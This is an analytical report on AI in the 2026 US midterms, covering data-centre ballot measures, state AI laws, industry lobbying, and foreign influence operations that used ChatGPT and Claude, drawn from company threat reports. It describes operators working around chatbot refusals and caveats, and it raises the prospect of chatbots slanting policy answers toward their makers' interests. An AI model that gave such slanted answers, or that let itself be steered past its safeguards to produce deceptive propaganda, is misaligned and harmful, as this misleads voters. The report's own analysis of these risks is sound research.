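On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They went against the industry on every measure except the one in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an early report of more than 30 localities in nine states, which was probably written before all the results were in. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators that want tax breaks.

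These votes are better evidence of public opinion than the races for Congress, because people were answering a question about the technology rather than choosing between parties. But measures reach the ballot where opponents are organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates how well opponents would do in a national vote. People were also voting on local data centres that affect their electricity bills, and someone who doesn't want one nearby may have no view on whether OpenAI should submit to an audit.

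How much AI matters to voters depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen faster than any other. Both results could be right, because asking about one issue by name tends to inflate its apparent importance, and data centres became more prominent over the summer. In March, 57% of voters in an NBC poll already thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

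### The laws that passed and the attempts to override them

The closest thing to industry pressure stopping an AI safety law happened before any of these networks existed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Opponents needed to convince only Newsom, and it is impossible to say how much their arguments influenced his decision. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

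New York and Illinois followed California with their own laws. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had begun registering large AI developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

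Opponents therefore didn't prevent these laws, but they may have weakened them. The California law mainly requires developers to publish and report information, which is less than the vetoed bill would have required. Weakening a strict bill is a substantial achievement for a campaign, but it wouldn't show up in a count of laws passed.

The industry has mainly hoped that Congress would override the states. According to Quartz, a ban on state AI rules failed in Congress twice within five months in 2025. Large technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying, on all subjects, in nine months of that year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described the second attempt when Republicans began to circulate it that November.

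By June 2026, supporters of overriding state AI laws were offering federal rules in exchange, which suggests that it had become hard to win support for a ban on state laws without them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, four leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups objected too. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

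The 2026 midterms probably made rules on AI harder to stop. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and some Republicans have concluded that their party was on the wrong side of the issue. Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's former press secretary, made that case two days after the vote in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026). He wants the party to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028.

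None of this amounts to a federal safety law. A company that wants no national rules can be content if Congress agrees on nothing, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone for that to happen.

### What failed advertising says about AI persuasion

Tens of millions of dollars failed to turn voters in favour of the AI industry, but for several reasons this doesn't show that chatbots will fail too.

Much of the advertising never mentioned AI regulation. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that a Leading the Future affiliate ran for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. It called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but his win doesn't show whether Texans can be persuaded not to regulate AI. An advertisement in Kansas did promote AI, and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their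 own benefit. The candidate it supported lost, but the spending was only $81,000, and a single Senate race in a Democratic year can't show what effect the message had.

The super PACs' advertising could also have helped candidates who still lost, for example by reducing a six-point loss to five. Detecting that would take a randomised experiment like those on chatbots. The super PACs' opponents were advertising too. Merchant cites an analysis that found anti-technology or anti-data-centre advertisements by Democrats in more than 130 races, and these may have cancelled out any effect of the industry's money.

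Chen and colleagues found chatbots more persuasive than advertisements, but advertisements reach people who never asked for them. If persuasion by AI ever sways an AI bill, it will probably be through slanted answers to users' own questions, which the midterms didn't test.

The campaign does show that the messenger can become a liability. Graham's opponent in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributes Brockman's retreat to an intense backlash. Sledge found that only 5% of the two main networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and quotes observers who think the groups had noticed how unpopular they were. The groups could equally have been saving money in a year that looked bad for Republicans.

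A chatbot that argued for its maker's interests might meet the same hostility, but only if users noticed. Voters can see who paid for a television advertisement because the law requires a disclaimer, while a chatbot's slanted answer about an AI bill carries no such label. I expect hostility to the industry to protect people much better against open campaigning than against slanted answers.

### Two campaigns from China

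Foreign operators have tried to influence the same debate. In June 2026, OpenAI described two cases in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. In both, people who were probably in China used ChatGPT to write material for fake social media accounts. They gave it instructions in Chinese and hid their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China.

One group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans of various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The group took a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and asked for comic strips about the rising prices. It then posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories. One of its hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the posts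 criticised data centres.

OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Besides opposing data centres, they tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li. Pretending to be Chinese immigrants, they encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the country's "dark side". They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports on how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, test topics with advertisements and keep spare accounts in case the platform closed some.

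The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The cartoons were meant to show Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. The group also wrote in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for large groups of coordinated commenters. The group's vocabulary suggested a link to China's police and security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution it worked for.

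Accounts linked to this group had been claiming since late 2025 that ChatGPT had leaked their personal data, which OpenAI says was false. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have written those posts. The evidence for the link is that the accounts reposted each other and, in one case, quoted the same stranger's post within hours. OpenAI compares them with a pro-Chinese network that in 2022 attacked Lynas, a rare earths company, over a planned plant in Texas. Both targeted a foreign company in an industry that China's government had made a priority.

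Hardly anyone responded. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale because it stayed on one platform and most posts got little or no reaction. For the data-centre campaign, OpenAI says only that it found no meaningful breakout, though summaries sometimes put that campaign in Category One too. If its posts went up on several platforms, as the report says, it would be Category Two under Nimmo's definitions.

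The data-centre campaign opposed the expansion of AI, the opposite of what people usually fear from AI persuasion. Opposing expansion makes sense for a government that wants a rival's developers to slow down. As OpenAI describes them, neither campaign took a position on safety laws.

The campaign's operators also used a complaint that Americans already had. They didn't invent the auction prices or the newspaper report. A developer facing an angry town meeting could therefore easily misuse the findings by suggesting that the objectors are repeating Chinese propaganda. But posts that almost nobody saw can't explain 40 defeats in 41 votes, and an argument about electricity prices is no less accurate because a fake account has copied it. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and says it has no evidence that the operation changed public opinion.

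### The companies' interests and their chatbots

OpenAI needs data centres, and its president helped to pay for the campaign for lighter regulation. OpenAI's report on the Chinese accounts also describes data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth. The findings could still be correct. The screenshots show real posts, and OpenAI admits that they achieved little, which weakens the case for alarm. But only OpenAI can see all the prompts behind its attribution, so outsiders can't check much of it.

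Selective publication is a bigger worry than fabrication. Exposing a foreign campaign against data centres is good publicity for a company that wants to build them. If OpenAI found fake accounts praising data centres, or Anthropic found some demanding stricter AI laws, they would have less reason to report them. Independent researchers with access to the same records could check whether the published cases are typical.

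Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, even though it supports regulation. Its opponents at Leading the Future argue that rules entrench established companies, because new developers can't afford the compliance staff that large ones can. According to WYSU, Anthropic says it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation. Both could be true, since a law can make AI safer and also benefit the company that lobbied for it.

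The same conflicts could affect what chatbots tell their users. In the Chinese campaigns, ChatGPT wrote posts blaming data centres for higher bills, although OpenAI's business depends on data centres, so ChatGPT evidently wasn't trained to refuse to criticise the industry. This is limited evidence, because writing what a user orders is different from answering a neutral question. When someone asks whether Congress should override state AI laws, the model puts some arguments first and leaves others out. A chatbot's owner can shift such answers with a prompt alone, as xAI did with Grok.

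Because the companies disagree, researchers could test for this fairly well by putting the same questions about state laws, audits and data centres to ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants, in many different wordings. If all the assistants leaned towards regulation, the cause might be the text they learned from, since most of the public leans that way too. If Claude favoured state laws and ChatGPT favoured a federal override, each assistant's answers would match the views of the people who fund its maker's politics, which would be much harder to explain as an accident. Questions about another industry, such as whether drug companies should face stricter trials, would show whether a model's answers favour regulation in general or make an exception for its own maker.

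A slant of this kind could arise without anyone ordering it. A model trained on many of its maker's policy papers might reproduce their arguments. The effect on a voter deciding what to think of a bill would be the same as if the slant were deliberate.

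## How foreign influence operations use AI to produce their material

The Chinese accounts that OpenAI caught complaining about American data centres used ChatGPT mostly for short posts and cartoons. Other operations use AI for far more of the work, which used to take a large staff. According to figures in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had 400 people in 2016 producing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, or about two and a half per person, across 470 pages, accounts and groups.

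AI companies can see this work in progress because operators type their instructions into the companies' systems. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine operations it had disrupted since December 2025, run from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. The operations in Kenya and Bangladesh were domestic but used much the same methods as the foreign ones.

### From the plan to the finished post

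Planning an influence operation involves a lot of paperwork, which a language model can write quickly. People working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies had Claude draft doctrine manuals, campaign plans and ministry documents, including plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a staffed office. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), US Senator Mark Warner calls AI's help with planning and choosing audiences "a significant evolution in the threat". Nobody has shown that these plans work better than ones people would have written without AI.

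Operators use AI to choose audiences by combining data that would take analysts months to sort. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform drew on census data and millions of voter records to find disputes about race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 constituencies. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a chatbot personal data made it barely more persuasive. Such data may be more useful for deciding which disputes to stir up than for wording the message.

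Operators also use AI to invent people, creating profile photographs and biographies for reporters who don't exist. One group impersonated a real activist. Anthropic links the group to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The group had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy the style, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know about the impersonation. Of the nine cases, this is the most similar to the conversations in persuasion experiments, but nobody measured whether the contacts changed their minds.

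AI saves labour most obviously in writing. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, one after another, to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. In Kenya, a marketer ordered political tweets from Claude in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. The marketer had already decided what the tweets should argue, so Claude supplied only the quantity and the natural wording. Operators also make videos with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico that was probably faked with AI.

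AI translation helps influence operations reach a wider audience. The Iranian operators worked in six languages and planned to use 20. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) points out that Chinese firms have few skilled staff who know the relevant foreign languages well enough. AI may therefore help them more than it helps Russia's state media, which already employ journalists in many languages.

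The last stage is hiding the source. The Malaysian platform's fake news site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets as independent Malaysian reporting. Another operator, whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. This person also wrote testimony on Sudan for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure neither speech mentioned the UAE.

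Attempts to disguise AI-written text can garble it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT article that was garbled when somebody removed its long dashes before it appeared on a Ghanaian website. A second case in the report suggests that the writing may matter little to an operation's reach. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six different accounts posted one each. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views and came from an account with 827.

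### Russian state media and a radio station in Bangui

Anthropic removed four accounts used to produce material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a state news agency. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made them seem to have several independent sources. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

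A contractor used Claude to write articles in Spanish for Latin American readers, some of them for a Telegram channel that posed as independent. An employee of another state outlet used it for captions, headlines and voiceover scripts based on material from Russian newswires, the foreign intelligence service and the defence ministry. At least one of these items went on air. In one of the state-media cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

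Anthropic gives these desks no rating on the Breakout Scale. The scale measures spread, so it doesn't suit broadcasters, which have an audience from the start. One Telegram post that matched Claude's text had about 2,000 views. Anthropic doesn't know what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude. The case is good evidence that individual employees could produce more, but it doesn't show whether the outlets published more or reached more people.

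The operation in the Central African Republic received the highest rating of the nine, Category Four. Its main outlet was Radio Lengo Songo in the capital, Bangui. According to All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. A Russian speaker in Bangui had Claude write pro-Russian and anti-French news that sounded like the work of a local journalist. The operation also got its material onto the national broadcaster, in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

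Much of the work was personnel management. Claude drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with a scoring system for deciding which staff to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scores rewarded political views, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Claude did refuse to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

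The Category Four rating needs a caveat because the operation's backers had built the radio station themselves, years before Claude existed. The local news outlets and the national broadcaster are better evidence of breakout, but the rating still reflects a distribution system that Russia already had. It shows little about how far AI-written material would spread without one.

### Seventy news sites from one advertising agency

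LKM Company, the French advertising agency that rewrote news stories with opposite slants, had no such system and tried to build one. Within ten weeks in mid-2025, it registered web addresses for about 70 invented news outlets and gave each a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible reaction, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two. It concluded that LKM was selling influence to clients, because the articles' politics changed from one audience to another. The best clue to a client is a group of 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mostly supported its government in the dispute with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles on that conflict within three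 minutes of each other.

Those 318 articles are under 4% of the 8,913 total, however. Anthropic couldn't identify any customer or find evidence that a government was directing the work. Perhaps much of the rest was filler to make the sites look like real newsrooms and rank higher in search results. If so, the total greatly overstates how much propaganda anyone paid for.

| Who ran the operation | Intended audience | Breakout category |
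| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian media coordinator in Bangui | Central African Republic | Four |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iran and other countries | Three |
| Operator linked to UAE officials | UN bodies and people following the war in Sudan | Three |
| One supporter of the Awami League | Rural Bangladesh | Three |
| French advertising agency | Six continents | Two |
| Turkish technology company | Malaysia | Two |
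| People linked to the People's Mojahedin | Iranians at home and abroad | Two |
| Kenyan marketer | Kenya | One |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | None given |

Some of the Category Three ratings look too high. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. By Nimmo's definitions, that would be Category Two. Anthropic rated the UAE case on similar grounds.

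### A think tank with stolen research

An operation can also look respectable without using AI to write much of its material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles credited to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

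The institute produced its own index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, with reports that attacked countries such as France and Germany. One article called a former German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the party colours, and "svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", so the text was probably machine-translated from Russian or a related language.

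People who were very likely in Russia used ChatGPT mainly for promotion. They had it write posts about the institute's articles for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian. They also had it reply to real Substack users, write German posts criticising Ukraine, and draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

OpenAI discusses the website under the heading "Non-AI activity", but it found only that its own models hadn't written the articles or the country reports. Another company's model could have written some of them. The operators hardly needed AI for the copied papers, because they could steal real scholarship that was more convincing than anything they were likely to generate.

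Most of the campaign's posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### What GoLaxy sells and what it has done

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, followed a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents that appeared to come from inside GoLaxy, a Beijing company spun off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that Goldstein and a colleague, Brett Benson, came to believe the company had many AI personas that could adapt to individual targets. GoLaxy denied the claims. Pages about its government relationships disappeared from its website when The New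 York Times asked for comment.

Axios could not verify the documents when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* in August 2025, because they were still private. Goldstein and Benson have since put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, then found four social media accounts that it confidently ties to GoLaxy, partly because engineers named in the documents followed or befriended two of them. This supports the documents' authenticity, but a genuine sales pitch can still exaggerate. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that GoLaxy's staff apparently wrote the pitch for senior leaders of the Academy, whom they had good reason to impress.

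| Subject | Claims and plans in the files | Evidence of actual use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | A system that follows political opinion in Taiwan and elsewhere | A finished weekly report covering 634,448 online items before Taiwan's election of January 2024 |
| Fake accounts | Hundreds of human-like accounts run from one dashboard | Four accounts that Doublethink Lab ties to the firm |
| Personas | At least 100, able to converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English | The files admit difficulty in creating convincing accounts |
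| Automation | AI that writes and distributes comments, reposts and likes by itself | Mostly still in testing, according to Ohlberg |
| American politicians | Profiles of at least 117 members of Congress | The profiles themselves, which don't show that a campaign followed |

The dates in Axios's report are another reason for doubt. It repeats an allegation that GoLaxy used its personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to defend Hong Kong's 2020 security law, and it connects the personas with DeepSeek's reasoning model. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, so any earlier campaign must have used something else, and the alleged work in Hong Kong came more than two years before ChatGPT.

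There is stronger evidence of GoLaxy's links to the state. Its listed clients include a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, though Goldstein and Benson acknowledge in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government formally controls the company. Ohlberg sees GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that sell opinion monitoring to officials, mostly for use within China. Abroad, these firms can't censor their opponents, and platforms try to remove their accounts. Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease some of these problems, and warns that even crude networks can silence people by flooding a discussion or mass-reporting their posts.

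### DCWeekly before and after AI

Case reports usually can't show how much AI adds, because investigators rarely know what the same operation produced without it. DCWeekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, is an exception. It presented invented stories as news, including one about Ukraine's president buying yachts. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

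Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from a few sites such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and changed little beyond the name of the source. After that, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording stopped matching other websites and because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

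After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers compared this period with the busier months earlier in the year because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the gain.

The rise in output is surprising, because copying an article is quicker than having a model rewrite it. AI may have saved time in choosing the articles. Some of the leaked notes included an importance score for the source article, so the operators had probably automated part of the selection. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators also hired more people or decided to expand at the same time. The 2.4 figure therefore measures the change at one site when it reorganised its work around AI, and AI may not have caused all of the increase.

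The subject matter also changed, with guns and crime becoming more prominent even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, based on a rise from 0.29 to 0.45 in a measure of how many topics an average article mixes together. This is weak evidence about the range of the whole site, and the longer list of sources is better evidence.

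To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both cases. With only ten articles from each period, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

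The older articles were copied from professional partisan writers, so the comparison also measures AI rewriting against their work. Matching them is a respectable result for a 2023 model. An operation whose own staff had been writing in poor English might gain more from AI.

Most of these articles served as a backdrop for the invented stories and may not have been meant to persuade. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who co-wrote the study, have since measured how fabricated stories about Ukraine's president spread from the Russian campaign Storm-1516. In their introduction to an interview with the two, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and mostly try to change what people talk about. For that purpose, publishing twice as much could be worth more than making each article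 more convincing.

### How the European Union counts incidents

The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024.

An incident is an action that one or more operators carry out with a particular objective and an intent to deceive. Analysts logged about 43,000 posts, videos and other items from 10,500 websites and accounts, an average of about 80 per incident. An incident counts towards the 27% if the operators used AI to make or distribute any of the content, so one cloned voice in a video counts as much as a network that runs entirely on AI.

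The figures also depend on analysts noticing the AI. Synthetic voices and pictures are often recognizable, but competent AI text usually isn't, so the true share could be well above 27%. Operators very probably did use more AI as the number rose from 41 to 147, but analysts may also have become better at spotting it or looked for it more carefully.

The sample depends on what the EEAS monitors, which doesn't include every region or language, and the EEAS warns that its data aren't representative. X accounted for 88% of the activity, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other large platforms. Ukraine was the most frequent target with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107 and Moldova with 94, all countries that the EU has strong reasons to watch. The EEAS attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, though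 they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

The foreword published with these figures describes an "exponential" increase in the use of AI, but the EEAS's own analysts found that much of the AI material was poor, operators preferred quantity to quality, and few real users engaged with it. Average viewers could easily tell that some of Storm-1516's videos were fake.

### What companies' threat reports miss

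A company can report only what people do with its own models. Open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, can run on the user's own computers, where the developer can't see prompts or ban accounts.

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and it found this out only because the user came back for help with the report. The user's other reports mentioned teams experimenting with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

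The refusal may have made little difference to the campaign, which probably had little reach anyway. Its YouTube videos got single-digit views, and the user said one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (about 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

*How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russian operators also use Chinese models. Nobody can say what share of operations run on open-weight models. Such operations seldom appear in company reports, but that is not evidence that they are rare. A state agency with its own computers and something to hide has good reasons to prefer open-weight models.

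Even when an operation uses commercial models, each company may see only part of it. The Bangladeshi operator used Claude to write image prompts, then probably took the prompts to another company's model, since Claude couldn't generate the images. Companies partly make up for this by sharing leads. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan marketer, and one from Meta led OpenAI to whoever wrote the garbled Ghanaian article.

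Anthropic published the most notable and novel cases it had found, so readers can't use them to estimate how common a method is. Careless operators are probably overrepresented. The Iranian users, for example, hid their location but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for.

An AI company can see little of what happens after an operation publishes its material. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the UAE-linked testimony as delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but its account of the case says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build a following, so their small audiences don't show that such operations usually fail. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats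 their effect on public opinion as unresolved.

Outside monitors such as the EEAS can find a suspicious post whichever model produced it, but they usually can't tell which model that was or what the operator asked for. Leaks such as the GoLaxy files, and mistakes such as the notes left in DCWeekly's articles, are among the few ways to find out what operators do with a model they run themselves.

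## How the material reaches people

AI makes influence material cheap to produce, but most of the operations exposed so far had more trouble finding readers than writing posts. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, published tens of thousands of posts and drew little response. Social networks mostly show people posts from accounts they follow or posts that others have already reacted to, so a new account with no followers struggles to reach people, however good its writing is.

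A user linked to Rybar generated tweets with ChatGPT, and the views they got suggest how much the account that posts a tweet matters. One tweet from a small account got 57 views, and the account would have needed more than 2,600 like it to match the most successful tweet. AI could write that many almost for free, but a platform would probably treat an account that posted them as spam.

### Four routes to an audience

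Fake accounts are the cheapest way to reach people, and operators can also make their posts look more popular than they are. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found Russian bots inflating the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the accounts belonged to Matryoshka, a Russian operation that puts the logos of real news outlets on its own clips. The inflated counts don't show how many people saw the posts, but they may persuade people that the posts are popular and impress whoever pays for the operation.

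State media already have an audience, but their ownership is public and governments can sanction them. Russia has therefore often relied on other people's audiences. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, in 2016 it used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites, in 2020 it hired freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it funnelled payments to prominent right-leaning American influencers. AI can help operators place material with other outlets. Drozdiak reports that Iranian operators used AI to polish articles and pitches to editors, and that a dozen online news outlets published the articles.

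Chatbots are the newest route. About half of American adults use them, and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, search for information with them, according to Pew figures in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Because these people come with a question, an operator can reach them without followers by publishing a page that the chatbot's search tool will find.

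| Channel | How operators get an audience | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake accounts | They build a following or buy reactions | Low cost, and easy to deny | Few real followers, and platforms can remove them |
| State media | They already have one | A regular audience | The source is obvious, and sanctions can restrict it |
| Real influencers and journalists | They pay or deceive people with a following | The audience already trusts the speaker | Higher cost, and the people involved can talk or face prosecution |
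| Chatbots | They publish pages for search tools to find | The answer seems impartial | Operators can't control the answer, and better sources can displace theirs |

Nobody has compared all four in the same campaign, so any ranking is a judgement. For now, an established account or outlet is probably worth more than a large number of new ones. Chatbots could change that, because software can read thousands of pages that no person would open.

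### How Storm-1516 combines the channels

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation best known for fake whistleblower videos. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, the Clemson University researchers who also studied DCWeekly, spotted it in late 2023, when new YouTube channels began posting similar videos about corruption in Ukraine. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that the operation grew out of the Internet Research Agency and took on some of the agency's staff. Storm-1516 also has links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US Treasury found that the GRU had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites, and Britain later sanctioned the think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516.

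VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, or about four a month. Thirty-five targeted Ukraine's leaders, and about 20 concerned elections in Europe and the United States. In each operation, a throwaway account or a paid stranger posing as a witness posted fabricated material, and websites made to look like news outlets reported it. Russian state media, embassies and other networks then spread the report, and a state broadcaster could say that it was only quoting other media.

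Famous people sometimes spread the operators' material without being paid. Vance, Musk and Donald Trump Jr. have passed on false stories that researchers attribute to Storm-1516 or another Russian network, according to YAC News. According to the same article, no published evidence shows contact between the operation and Trump's campaign or any Republican body.

Published estimates of the operation's reach need to be read carefully. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, estimates that 30 of the operation's false claims about France and Germany reached hundreds of millions of viewers. The two countries together have about 150 million people, so the figure must include people elsewhere, repeated views by the same people, or both.

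### The fake accusation against James Talarico

Someone opened an account on X in the name of a real former pupil of a US Senate candidate. The day after early voting began, the account posted two videos in which a man using the pupil's name accused the candidate of sexual assault.

The accusation was false. The real Lewis told a fact-checking site the next day that he wasn't the man in the videos and that Talarico had been "a great teacher". He suspected that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). But Talarico had taught at that school from 2011 to 2013 and Lewis had been in the class, so anyone who checked those details would have found them true.

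According to Sellers (2026), in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*, about 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, and then larger political accounts took it up, including one with more than 185,000 followers. The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) traces that figure to Alethea, a threat intelligence company that gave it to The New York Times. The Council on Foreign Relations reports it as 850,000 people, but one person or bot can account for several views, though nobody has shown that bots inflated this count.

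Several research groups, including Graphika and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), attributed the videos to Storm-1516, Graphika with high confidence. Linvill found that accounts sharing the videos had also shared the operation's earlier material. In October 2024, Storm-1516 had spread a nearly identical accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, and Sellers reports that one of those videos got millions of views. The 2026 videos don't seem to have reached more people, so newer AI didn't obviously increase the operation's audience.

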